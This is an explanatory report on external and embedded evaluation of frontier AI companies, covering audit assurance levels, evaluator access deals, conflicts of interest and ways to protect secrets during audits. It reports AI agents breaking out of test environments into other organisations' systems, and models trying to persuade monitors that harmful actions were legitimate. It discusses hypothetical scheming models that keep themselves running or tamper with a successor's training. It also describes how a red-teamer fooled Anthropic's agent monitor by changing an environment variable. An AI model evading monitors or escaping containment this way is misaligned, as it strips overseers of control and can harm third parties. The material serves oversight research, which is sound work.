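Even a month of testing before release can start too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Developers use new models internally before they sell them, and the danger of that use depends partly on how well the company monitors its systems. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to work inside companies, but the timing of the break-in supports the argument.

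### How sure can the auditor be?

More access usually makes an audit's conclusions more certain. Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels that describe how certain those conclusions can be.

At AAL-1, a small team spends a few weeks or months on one system. It can query several versions, read some internal documents and interview key staff, but it takes most of the company's statements at face value. The team might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. It could easily miss an ability that takes great skill to bring out, or fail to notice that staff ignore a safety policy.

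An AAL-2 audit takes months and gives auditors grey-box access, unredacted safety arguments and interviews across several departments. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can therefore catch careless work and selective reporting in the areas they sample, but they still assume that those areas are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this level could be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it.

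The two higher levels are not yet feasible. At AAL-3, auditors would stay for years, with white-box access to every model and the authority to examine any part of the company. Reliable records of computing use would let them notice a large undisclosed training run. AAL-4 would have to withstand deception by a determined company with ample resources. It would require records that nobody can secretly alter, surprise inspections and physical checks of the hardware, much like the verification of arms control treaties. Brundage and colleagues suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if major investment began soon.

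They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit. They estimate that the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

### When more access is worth the cost

On those estimates, moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 costs about half a million dollars. The same money would pay people to grade roughly 300,000 answers, at two minutes per answer and $50 an hour. If those answers were independent and none failed, they would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. Extra queries are usually the better purchase for measuring how often a chatbot gives voters the wrong deadline, or how differently a lending model treats two groups. For these measurements, the auditor needs a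 representative sample and some assurance that the answers come from the real product, but has little use for the model's hidden layers.

When a developer claims that something is absent from its model, more queries are a poor substitute for deeper access. The developer might state that the model has no backdoor, that safety training has removed a dangerous skill, or that the model behaves the same when it isn't being tested. All of these claims could be false even if the model gave good answers to a large sample of queries. To check them, an auditor should ask for the means to retrain the model and look inside it, and should still report a search that finds nothing as weak evidence of absence. To check claims about how a company made its decisions, an auditor needs documents and interviews, which may be easier to provide than white-box access and reveal more.

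A sensible auditor would first ask for the layer nearest the output, measure how much it helps on the model in question, and request more if the gain justifies it. In the lie-detection task, one hidden layer provided almost all the benefit of seven levels of access, and each further disclosure gives a thief or a competitor more information to use. A company that refuses to share any internals could offer thirty times as many queries instead. That might be an adequate substitute for Mistral's model, but for most of the models that Goyal and colleagues tested, the auditor would still get slightly worse results than with internal access.

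## Evaluators working inside AI companies

An auditor who can examine every layer of a finished model still can't tell what earlier versions did inside the company. Developers use new models for their own coding and research well before releasing them. In 2026, OpenAI let some staff use a model trained to work on long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access to it. The company then turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring, but outsiders know about this only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

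### What tests of a finished model leave out

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was an outside evaluation of the older kind, but with more access than usual. METR (2026) used the final model and a version without safeguards, read the model's unedited reasoning, and received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about its main safety claims. But METR used the model through an API, so it could see how the model handled METR's tasks, but not what it did for OpenAI's staff or whether the company's monitors would have caught it misbehaving.

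Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks arise when a developer uses a model internally. A model with hidden aims might keep itself running on the company's computers without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. Either could happen before an evaluator receives the finished model. The same model is also safer at a developer that monitors all its AI agents than at one that monitors half of them, and an evaluator who tests only the model can't tell the two developers apart.

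Recent accidents support this argument. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes three cases that Anthropic disclosed after the Hugging Face break-in. During hacking tests, Anthropic's models reached the internet through badly configured test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. A Meta model reportedly did much the same. The models reached real victims because of mistakes in the companies' setups, and an evaluator who tested the same models on other computers could not have noticed those mistakes.

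METR had already tried reviewing whole companies instead of single models. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR its most capable internal model and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to run at regular intervals, regardless of what the companies release. But METR relied on what the companies told it for most of its information about what happened inside them.

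### Pledges and an accord

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

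The White House wanted the industry to police itself. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes an official who complained that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything". Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This is much weaker than Amodei's pledge because, as worded, a company could comply by asking an outside firm to test a finished model for two weeks.

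### What the companies agreed to

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had brought in six METR employees. They have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools on much the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, its models' architecture from six METR evaluators who otherwise have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic argues that a leak of the architecture would be damaging, since evaluators also work with other companies, and that the architecture rarely matters for judging risk. When it does matter, staff can share it with special approval. On other subjects, Anthropic encourages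 employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. The six work separately from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who have other projects with Anthropic.

The same article describes Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture and its AI business, Faculty. Accenture and Faculty will test models, attack them, assess their alignment and check safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It would prefer that a pooled fund or a government paid, but no such source exists yet. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, has worked for Anthropic from outside the company. For one review it received an unredacted report, 110 pages of extra material, and answers to more than 70 questions over two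 months. Evaluators working inside the company could probably have asked many of those questions in a week.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's offer of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. Apollo's general policy is to ask for a fair market rate and refuse any payment that depends on the results (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025).

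| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Access | Tools and systems much like those of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, researchers |
| Scope | The company's level of risk, its incidents, how its safeguards work in practice | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
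| Duration | Ongoing | Four months |
| Payment | METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers | Apollo generally charges a market rate |
| Exit | Voluntary for Anthropic, with no law requiring it to continue | The pilot ends after four months, and no law requires OpenAI to renew it |

METR's agreement with OpenAI is narrower than its agreement with Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. METR can question versions of the model from different stages of the run and read transcripts and monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within that run, but it could miss a problem that arose in another run. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitors.

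Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which would make Goodfire closer to a second party than a third on the usual classification of auditors. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the report is right, Goodfire turned down a great deal of money to stay separate, which counts in its favour. The last member of the group is Transluce, a non-profit research lab. The group's first assessments all concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

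### What evaluators have found inside

METR made the first attempt in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about. In one case, changing one environment variable (a setting that programs read when they run) made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so monitors were much less likely to check it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

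OpenAI allowed a similar test that autumn. METR's *Updates* records that one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring system and also found new vulnerabilities. These two tests are the best evidence so far that inside access is worth the effort. In a few weeks, one or two people found faults that companies with far more staff had overlooked. They probably did not find them all, since nothing suggests that new faults had stopped turning up after three weeks.

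The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in had a different purpose because the damage had already occurred. According to Charnock and colleagues, a small team from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. METR calls the work a brief investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

Hugging Face could see the attack from its side, but OpenAI held the transcripts of what its agents had done. Being on site also helped the investigators get a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved too limited, and question staff about how the company had put the data together. But they could not query the main model involved, so they couldn't test an explanation of the incident by putting the same situation to it again. Nor could they look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had far more material than a small team could read in six days,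 so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

An evaluator can learn a good deal from private documents alone. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR worked only from the company's internal risk report for August. They agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. The report contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitors responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought that models were more likely to sabotage safety research, and that the monitoring was weaker, than public information suggested.

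### Is Anthropic improving twice as fast?

METR also examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the access METR had between August 12 and October 29. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain the figures. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

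Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The estimate rests partly on a score that combines many benchmarks. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Anthropic's models had also improved fairly slowly for a period before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later change.

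METR therefore also relied on other evidence, most of which readers can't weigh. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The team ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October. For example, if the rate had doubled, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's contribution. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the increase came from AI.

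In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it need not conflict with the lower figure. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and did not speed up the rest, the whole would take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. The slow part might include waiting for a training run to finish or deciding which experiment to try next.

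The inquiry also found that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In August the company acknowledged publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In its private report, it gave a central estimate just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but conveyed more certainty than Anthropic had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

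Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a reply on X and added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic likens METR's team to resident bank examiners. Banks know more about their own risks than outsiders do, so regulators keep examiners inside the largest ones to spot trouble before it threatens the public. The same reasoning applies well to AI developers, but the evaluators inside them don't have bank examiners' powers. Under US law, a national bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, who may go through all its affairs and question its officers under oath. If something is badly wrong, the regulator can order the bank to change its conduct, fine it, or remove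 its managers.

METR can ask questions and publish what it learns, within limits, but it can't compel an answer or stop Anthropic from using a model. METR has said in the past that it did not claim to audit anyone or provide meaningful oversight. Gyges calls the comparison with banking deeply misleading and writes that bank regulators send wrongdoers to prison. That is an exaggeration, because prosecutors and courts do that, but bank regulators do have more authority than METR.

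For one year after leaving their agency, certain senior bank examiners may not legally take paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods before AI evaluators join a competitor of the company they evaluated. They point out that evaluators under such a rule could in some respects pose less risk to trade secrets than the company's own engineers, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

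METR can warn the public about what it finds, whereas bank examiners' findings on individual banks are generally confidential. Depositors have to trust the regulator to act on those findings, and it doesn't always do so. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. An AI evaluator, however, has to leave the response to others. A company that fears bad publicity may act on a warning, but one that is close to overtaking a rival may accept the publicity.

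### Ties, numbers and goodwill

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Curi notes that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to evaluating one.

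That is a fair defence of hiring from the industry, but it doesn't remove the conflicts. An evaluator could keep people with close personal ties off an assessment, as Apollo already does with anyone who has a financial interest in the company. METR would have fewer people to choose from if it did this strictly.

Gyges also doubts METR's financial independence. METR takes no money from frontier developers but accepts free use of their models for research, which could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges traces some of METR's other income to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. That income includes a recent $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, though Gyges admits to having no proof that anyone meant the RAND money for METR. In August, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. That should make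 it easier for METR to walk away from any one company, although the figure is little guide to the donors' interests.

METR's published work is better evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate and criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. The October and November reviews were also critical. An evaluator that wanted only to please its host would not have written these criticisms. But METR agreed in the October and November reviews that the risk was low, and these reviews don't show how METR would behave if it thought Anthropic should stop using a model, when pressure from friends and funders would be greatest.

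A more practical problem is that the teams are small. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, so the six at Anthropic are about a sixth of its staff, and teams of that size at five developers would take 30 people. Six people can't follow everything done at a company with thousands of employees, and Gyges concludes that METR could not even record it all. But they can sample it, as financial auditors do, and the monitoring tests suggest that even one or two people with a clear target can find serious faults. Apollo Research also argues for specialist outsiders, because detecting a deceptive model takes skills that product teams don't otherwise need. It suggests that one evaluator could gather those skills and use them at several developers, but accepts that this works only if such assessments become normal practice across the industry.

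All of this access depends on the companies' willingness to keep providing it. Gyges thinks METR's staff will know that Anthropic can remove them if they become difficult. Henry Papadatos, who directs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that companies' voluntary openness was good but insufficient because it rested "on their goodwill". Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments expose cooperative companies to embarrassment and legal trouble that companies can avoid by refusing. Anthropic says every frontier developer should give evaluators this kind of access. By December 15, 2026, it aims to publish a proposal for government help with embedded evaluation, covering who funds the evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent.

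OpenAI's critics complain mainly about scope. Altman pledged employee-like access, but in November OpenAI offered access tailored to each agreed assessment. Mowshowitz considers the four evaluators credible and their projects valuable, but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, which mostly shows how little the accord requires. A narrow assessment can still be good, since four months on one subject may produce more than a year of unfocused investigation. But evaluators with a fixed scope are unlikely to find a problem that neither they nor the company anticipated.

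Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access also has to produce results that other people can use. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Suppose one evaluator reports that a company's monitors caught 95% of attacks, and another reports 80% at a rival. The rival may have worse monitors, or its evaluator may have used more effective attacks. Readers could tell which only if both evaluators had also tried a common set of attacks, but developers and evaluators have not agreed on one.

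### Conditions for a credible arrangement

On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks companies to choose evaluators that they neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. It also asks companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Under the letter's conditions, evaluators should be open about their methods and access, able to speak directly to the company's board, and protected from lawsuits and loss of funding over unwelcome findings. They should also have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

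Neither company meets all of these conditions. Anthropic comes closer on access, although the letter makes no exception for model architecture. OpenAI does better on variety, with four organisations to Anthropic's one at the highest level of access, though Anthropic eventually wants several. METR works at both companies, so anything its methods miss could go unnoticed at both, but OpenAI is more likely to catch it because of its other evaluators.

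The letter's signatories include staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, whose organisations would benefit from better access and funding. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, have no such obvious stake. The letter recommends the AEF-1 standard, a set of terms for outside evaluations that the same three organisations have begun to adopt, but concedes that far more work is necessary. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously and to cover at least how a company monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's four-month pilot with Apollo would not meet the requirement to run continuously.

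Apollo concentrates on scheming, which means that a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove each one. It warns that the exercise may not amount to much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make:

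- training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's controls
- strong tests and attacks found no tendency to do so
- the model never attempted it during internal use
- if the model reasoned about doing so, the developer would detect it

The claim about internal use is the hardest to establish by reading records. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks in a month, and an evaluator reads the records of 3,000 chosen at random and finds no attempt at subversion, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. There could still have been up to about 1,000 attempts that month.

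The evaluator can learn more by testing the monitors that watch every task. If the monitors catch 90% of the attempts that the evaluator plants, and would catch real ones independently at the same rate, they have a 1% chance of missing two real attempts in a row. But a model that finds a trick the monitors miss can use it every time, so monitors that miss the first attempt may also miss the second. Jurkovic and colleagues found a gap of this kind in Anthropic's August report. The company had measured how well its models could hide harmful actions, but its measurement didn't cover attempts to persuade the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which models made in later incidents.

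## Protecting secrets while an audit runs

An evaluator who finds a trick that a company's monitors miss has learned something a saboteur could use. Developers cite security as a reason for restricting what outsiders see, though some of their worries are better founded than others. Protections range from a standard nondisclosure agreement, which takes a few hours of a lawyer's time, to a cryptographic proof, which can take 95 times as much computing as producing the answer it verifies.

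### What could leak, and whom it would hurt

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) give the fullest list of risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after consulting 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, governments and the security industry. Google supported the project. The authors acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and their ratings reflect expert judgement rather than counts of incidents.

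Theft of a model's weights would hurt the company, which may have spent tens of millions of dollars on training. It could also hurt the public, because a thief can remove the model's safeguards. Only someone who can read the weights can copy them directly. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers the files for its LLaMA model, and the whole model, weights included, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues list, this is the only one that began with access for outside researchers.

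People can also imitate a model without having its weights by training another model on its answers. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this. Any customer can try it, so an auditor with ordinary black-box access adds little to the risk.

A leak of design details, such as a model's architecture and training methods, would mostly help competitors. An auditor might read these details in documents or infer them from grey-box access. Researchers have shown that the probabilities a model gives to each word can reveal some of its internal dimensions. This is good evidence that grey-box access can expose design details, but dimensions are only a small part of a design, and documents hold far more. In 2025 US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing information about the company's AI computing systems, though the employee was not an auditor.

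Training data may contain private information about many people, and competitors would like to have the data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add that companies may keep their data hidden to avoid copyright claims. The public has much less reason to respect that motive. Careless storage has already exposed details of training data. Business Insider found that a contractor had left open a folder listing websites for use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models, although it found no sign that anyone had misused the list.

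A leak of users' conversation records would hurt the users most. The RUSI taskforce has no separate category for these records, which is a gap now that some evaluators work inside companies and read transcripts. In the closest case on its list, from August 2025, thieves stole login tokens from a chatbot made by Salesloft. The thieves used the tokens to take large volumes of customer data from businesses that had connected the chatbot to their Salesforce accounts. The businesses lost this data even though the outside supplier they had trusted was honest.

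Auditors may also learn dangerous information, such as which requests get past a filter. To measure what a model can do, they often need a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, and that version could help someone plan a cyberattack. Hurel and colleagues give no example of an evaluator misusing such a version. Criminals already misuse released models. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a hacker had used Claude against at least 17 organisations. The added danger therefore depends on how much more the unrestricted version would help them.

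The hardest leak to detect is an evaluator passing on know-how they remember. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an evaluator who has seen how one company solved a problem might unintentionally steer the other towards the same solution. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* raises this possibility but cites no case of it in AI.

The same paper says a leak by an evaluator is unlikely. No such leaks are known, but this is weak evidence because evaluators have mostly had black-box access and companies disclose few security incidents of any kind.

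### The RUSI taskforce's tiers

Hurel and colleagues match each type of access with the harm it could enable, using the access levels AL1 to AL3. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access. "Medium" means that the access helps an attacker considerably, and "low" that it helps only a little or indirectly. These are some of their ratings:

| Access | Level | Theft of the model | Copying its design | Tampering | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
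|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | AL1–AL2 | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | AL2–AL3 | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | AL2–AL3 | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | AL2–AL3 | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | AL1–AL2 | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A developer can start with the auditor's question and find the row it falls in. An auditor looking for a backdoor needs to read the model's internals, so the main dangers are theft and accidental exposure. The developer could provide a workspace that blocks file exports, record each session, and require the auditor to delete any notes about the internals afterwards. An auditor who wants to retrain the model needs to change its internals, which the taskforce considers the riskiest access overall. Giving that auditor a separate copy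 in an isolated environment removes most of the danger of tampering, because customers never use the copy.

The ratings are too coarse for deciding individual requests. "Reading internals" covers everything from one hidden layer to the full weights, and Goyal and colleagues found that one layer provided nearly all the benefit in detecting lies. A company could grant access to one layer at far less risk than the table's rating for internals. The "high" rating for queries should also be read with care, because ordinary customers can also look for ways around the safeguards.

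Almost every kind of access becomes more dangerous when passwords are stolen or accounts stay open after an audit ends. Both problems are common in ordinary computer security and easy to fix.

### Contracts, rooms and accounts

A secrecy agreement sets out what the evaluator must keep confidential, for how long, and the penalties for a breach. It can also forbid the evaluator to use the information for a competitor. The agreement gives an honest evaluator a strong reason to be careful, but it doesn't stop hackers from breaking into the evaluator's computers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, warn that such agreements should not weaken protection for whistleblowers. A broadly worded agreement can also give the company some control over what the evaluator publishes.

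Before granting access, a company can screen the evaluator's staff and inspect the evaluating organisation's security. The taskforce recommends both. However, a university group or a small non-profit may fail strict checks that a large consultancy passes easily. If only two or three firms qualify, they are more likely to share blind spots.

Auditors can avoid the problem of weak security at their own offices by using the AI company's equipment, as METR's team at Anthropic does. The company can control what software these machines run and block copying to other devices. For the most sensitive documents, it can set up a reading room on its premises and have staff escort visitors, as other industries routinely do.

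Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site work the safest format. In March 2025 they thought it unfeasible in general, because governments would resist foreign inspectors and no international body existed to overrule those governments. This objection applies to compulsory cross-border inspections. They supported voluntary visits, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since accepted.

Accounts should follow the principle of least privilege, so that each person can open only what their task requires, and they should expire automatically. Requiring a physical security key makes a stolen password much less useful. Activity logs record who opened which file and when. They can't block a theft, but they help to trace one and can deter people who know about them.

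Least privilege works better for an audit with a fixed question than for an open-ended one like the Hugging Face inquiry, whose investigators needed more transcripts than they first received. If a company gives evaluators only the files it considers relevant, they are unlikely to find a problem the company has overlooked. A sensible compromise is to let evaluators read a wide range of files but copy very little of what they read.

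Arranging these protections takes staff time, and a company may have few people who know how to do it. A single liaison and a standard set of terms would reduce the work. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control, and both sides jointly responsible for most of the procedures and all the contract terms. A developer that refuses access because it lacks technical controls is therefore the party best placed to build them.

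### Structured access

With structured access, the weights stay on the company's servers. The auditor sends commands through an interface that carries out permitted operations and blocks the rest. For example, an auditor could view one layer's activity while the model answers a question, or have the model retrained on a set of examples, but could not download the weights.

Limiting the speed of the connection also helps protect the model from being copied. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes. If the interface sends out at most 10 kilobytes a second, which is more than enough for text answers, copying the model would take about 230 days, and somebody would probably notice.

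A model's internal activity takes longer to send. If a layer consists of 5,000 numbers of two bytes each, its activity fills 10 kilobytes for every token (a word or piece of a word). For an answer of 1,000 tokens, sending the activity of that layer alone would take almost 17 minutes. The company can avoid the delay by running the auditor's analysis on its own servers and returning only the result, but it can then see what the auditor is looking for. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a 2023 proposal under which the company would have to read and approve all the auditor's code first.

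### Keeping the auditor's questions secret

An audit has a privacy problem when the evaluator needs information that the model's owner wants to keep private. If the owner also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private, Bucknall and colleagues call it a "mutual privacy" problem.

The company that owns an AI system wants to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and handling secrets safely. The easiest way to check is to log everything the evaluator does, but those logs can also reveal the test questions, which the company rarely needs to see.

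An evaluator has reason to object to sharing its test questions with a developer. Leaked questions could help attackers, and the developer could train later models on them. A developer that knows exactly what the evaluator will measure can also raise its model's score without making the model safer.

Volkswagen put software in its cars that recognised official emissions tests from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and let the cars pollute more at other times. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer would hardly need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

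Evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's servers, so the developer can record them. Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no data, but an evaluator cannot check whether they keep this promise. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. Evaluators who work on company laptops have even less privacy, since the company may also be able to read their notes and drafts.

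Sharing methods with the company being audited has advantages. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company can give evaluators more information about the model instead. Evaluators who withhold their methods may waste time rediscovering what the company already knows, but they keep their independence. They could also explain their methods after the results are final, when the company can criticise the test but no longer prepare for it.

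One solution is a neutral organisation that sees both sides' secrets and passes on only what each needs. This requires no new technology, but both sides would have to trust the organisation, and the company would have to give up some control. A secure enclave uses hardware to do much the same thing.

### Running a test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. An audit in one would go roughly as follows:

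1. The company and the auditor agree on a program that will run the test, and on what it may output.
2. The enclave loads the program. The hardware computes a fingerprint of everything it has loaded and signs it with a key that the chip's maker built in.
3. The company checks the fingerprint and the signature, then supplies the key to its encrypted weights. The auditor makes the same checks and supplies the key to the encrypted questions.
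4. The program puts the questions to the model and grades the answers inside the enclave.
5. The enclave releases the agreed result with a signature that ties it to the program, the questions and the model.

Both sides can inspect the program, but neither sees the other's data. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks this way. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a related scheme for protecting models, in which a server releases the keys only if every stage of start-up has the correct fingerprint. They described it as "just a sketch", according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the software company noze.

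The program's output could still reveal secrets if the two sides chose the program badly. If the enclave releases only the number of correct answers out of 1,000, that number can carry about 10 bits of information. A 200-gigabyte model contains 1.6 trillion bits, so nobody could steal the weights through the result. But 10 bits are enough to reveal a small secret, such as how many layers the model has. Fixing the program in advance prevents this, because the company can check that the program computes only the score.

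Early enclaves had practical limits. In a 2024 trial that Bucknall and colleagues describe, the evaluator could run only benchmarks and could see the model's architecture but not its weights. All parties also had to be online at the same time. An enclave suits a fixed test much better than an investigation in which the evaluator bases each question on the previous answer.

Enclaves run the model directly, so they avoid the heavy computation that cryptographic proofs require. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect the inputs to an audit, but did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Nvidia's H100 chips, which many companies use for such models, have had a confidential mode since at least 2023, so model size is probably a smaller obstacle than trust.

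*Attestable Audits* acknowledges that both sides have to trust the chip's maker. Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protections of its confidential mode, according to noze. This matters in an audit because the company being audited often owns the machine and has the most to gain from a false result. Putting the machine in a neutral data centre would help.

### A zero-knowledge audit, step by step

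A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It relies on mathematics and needs no special chip. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, set out how to use one to audit a language model:

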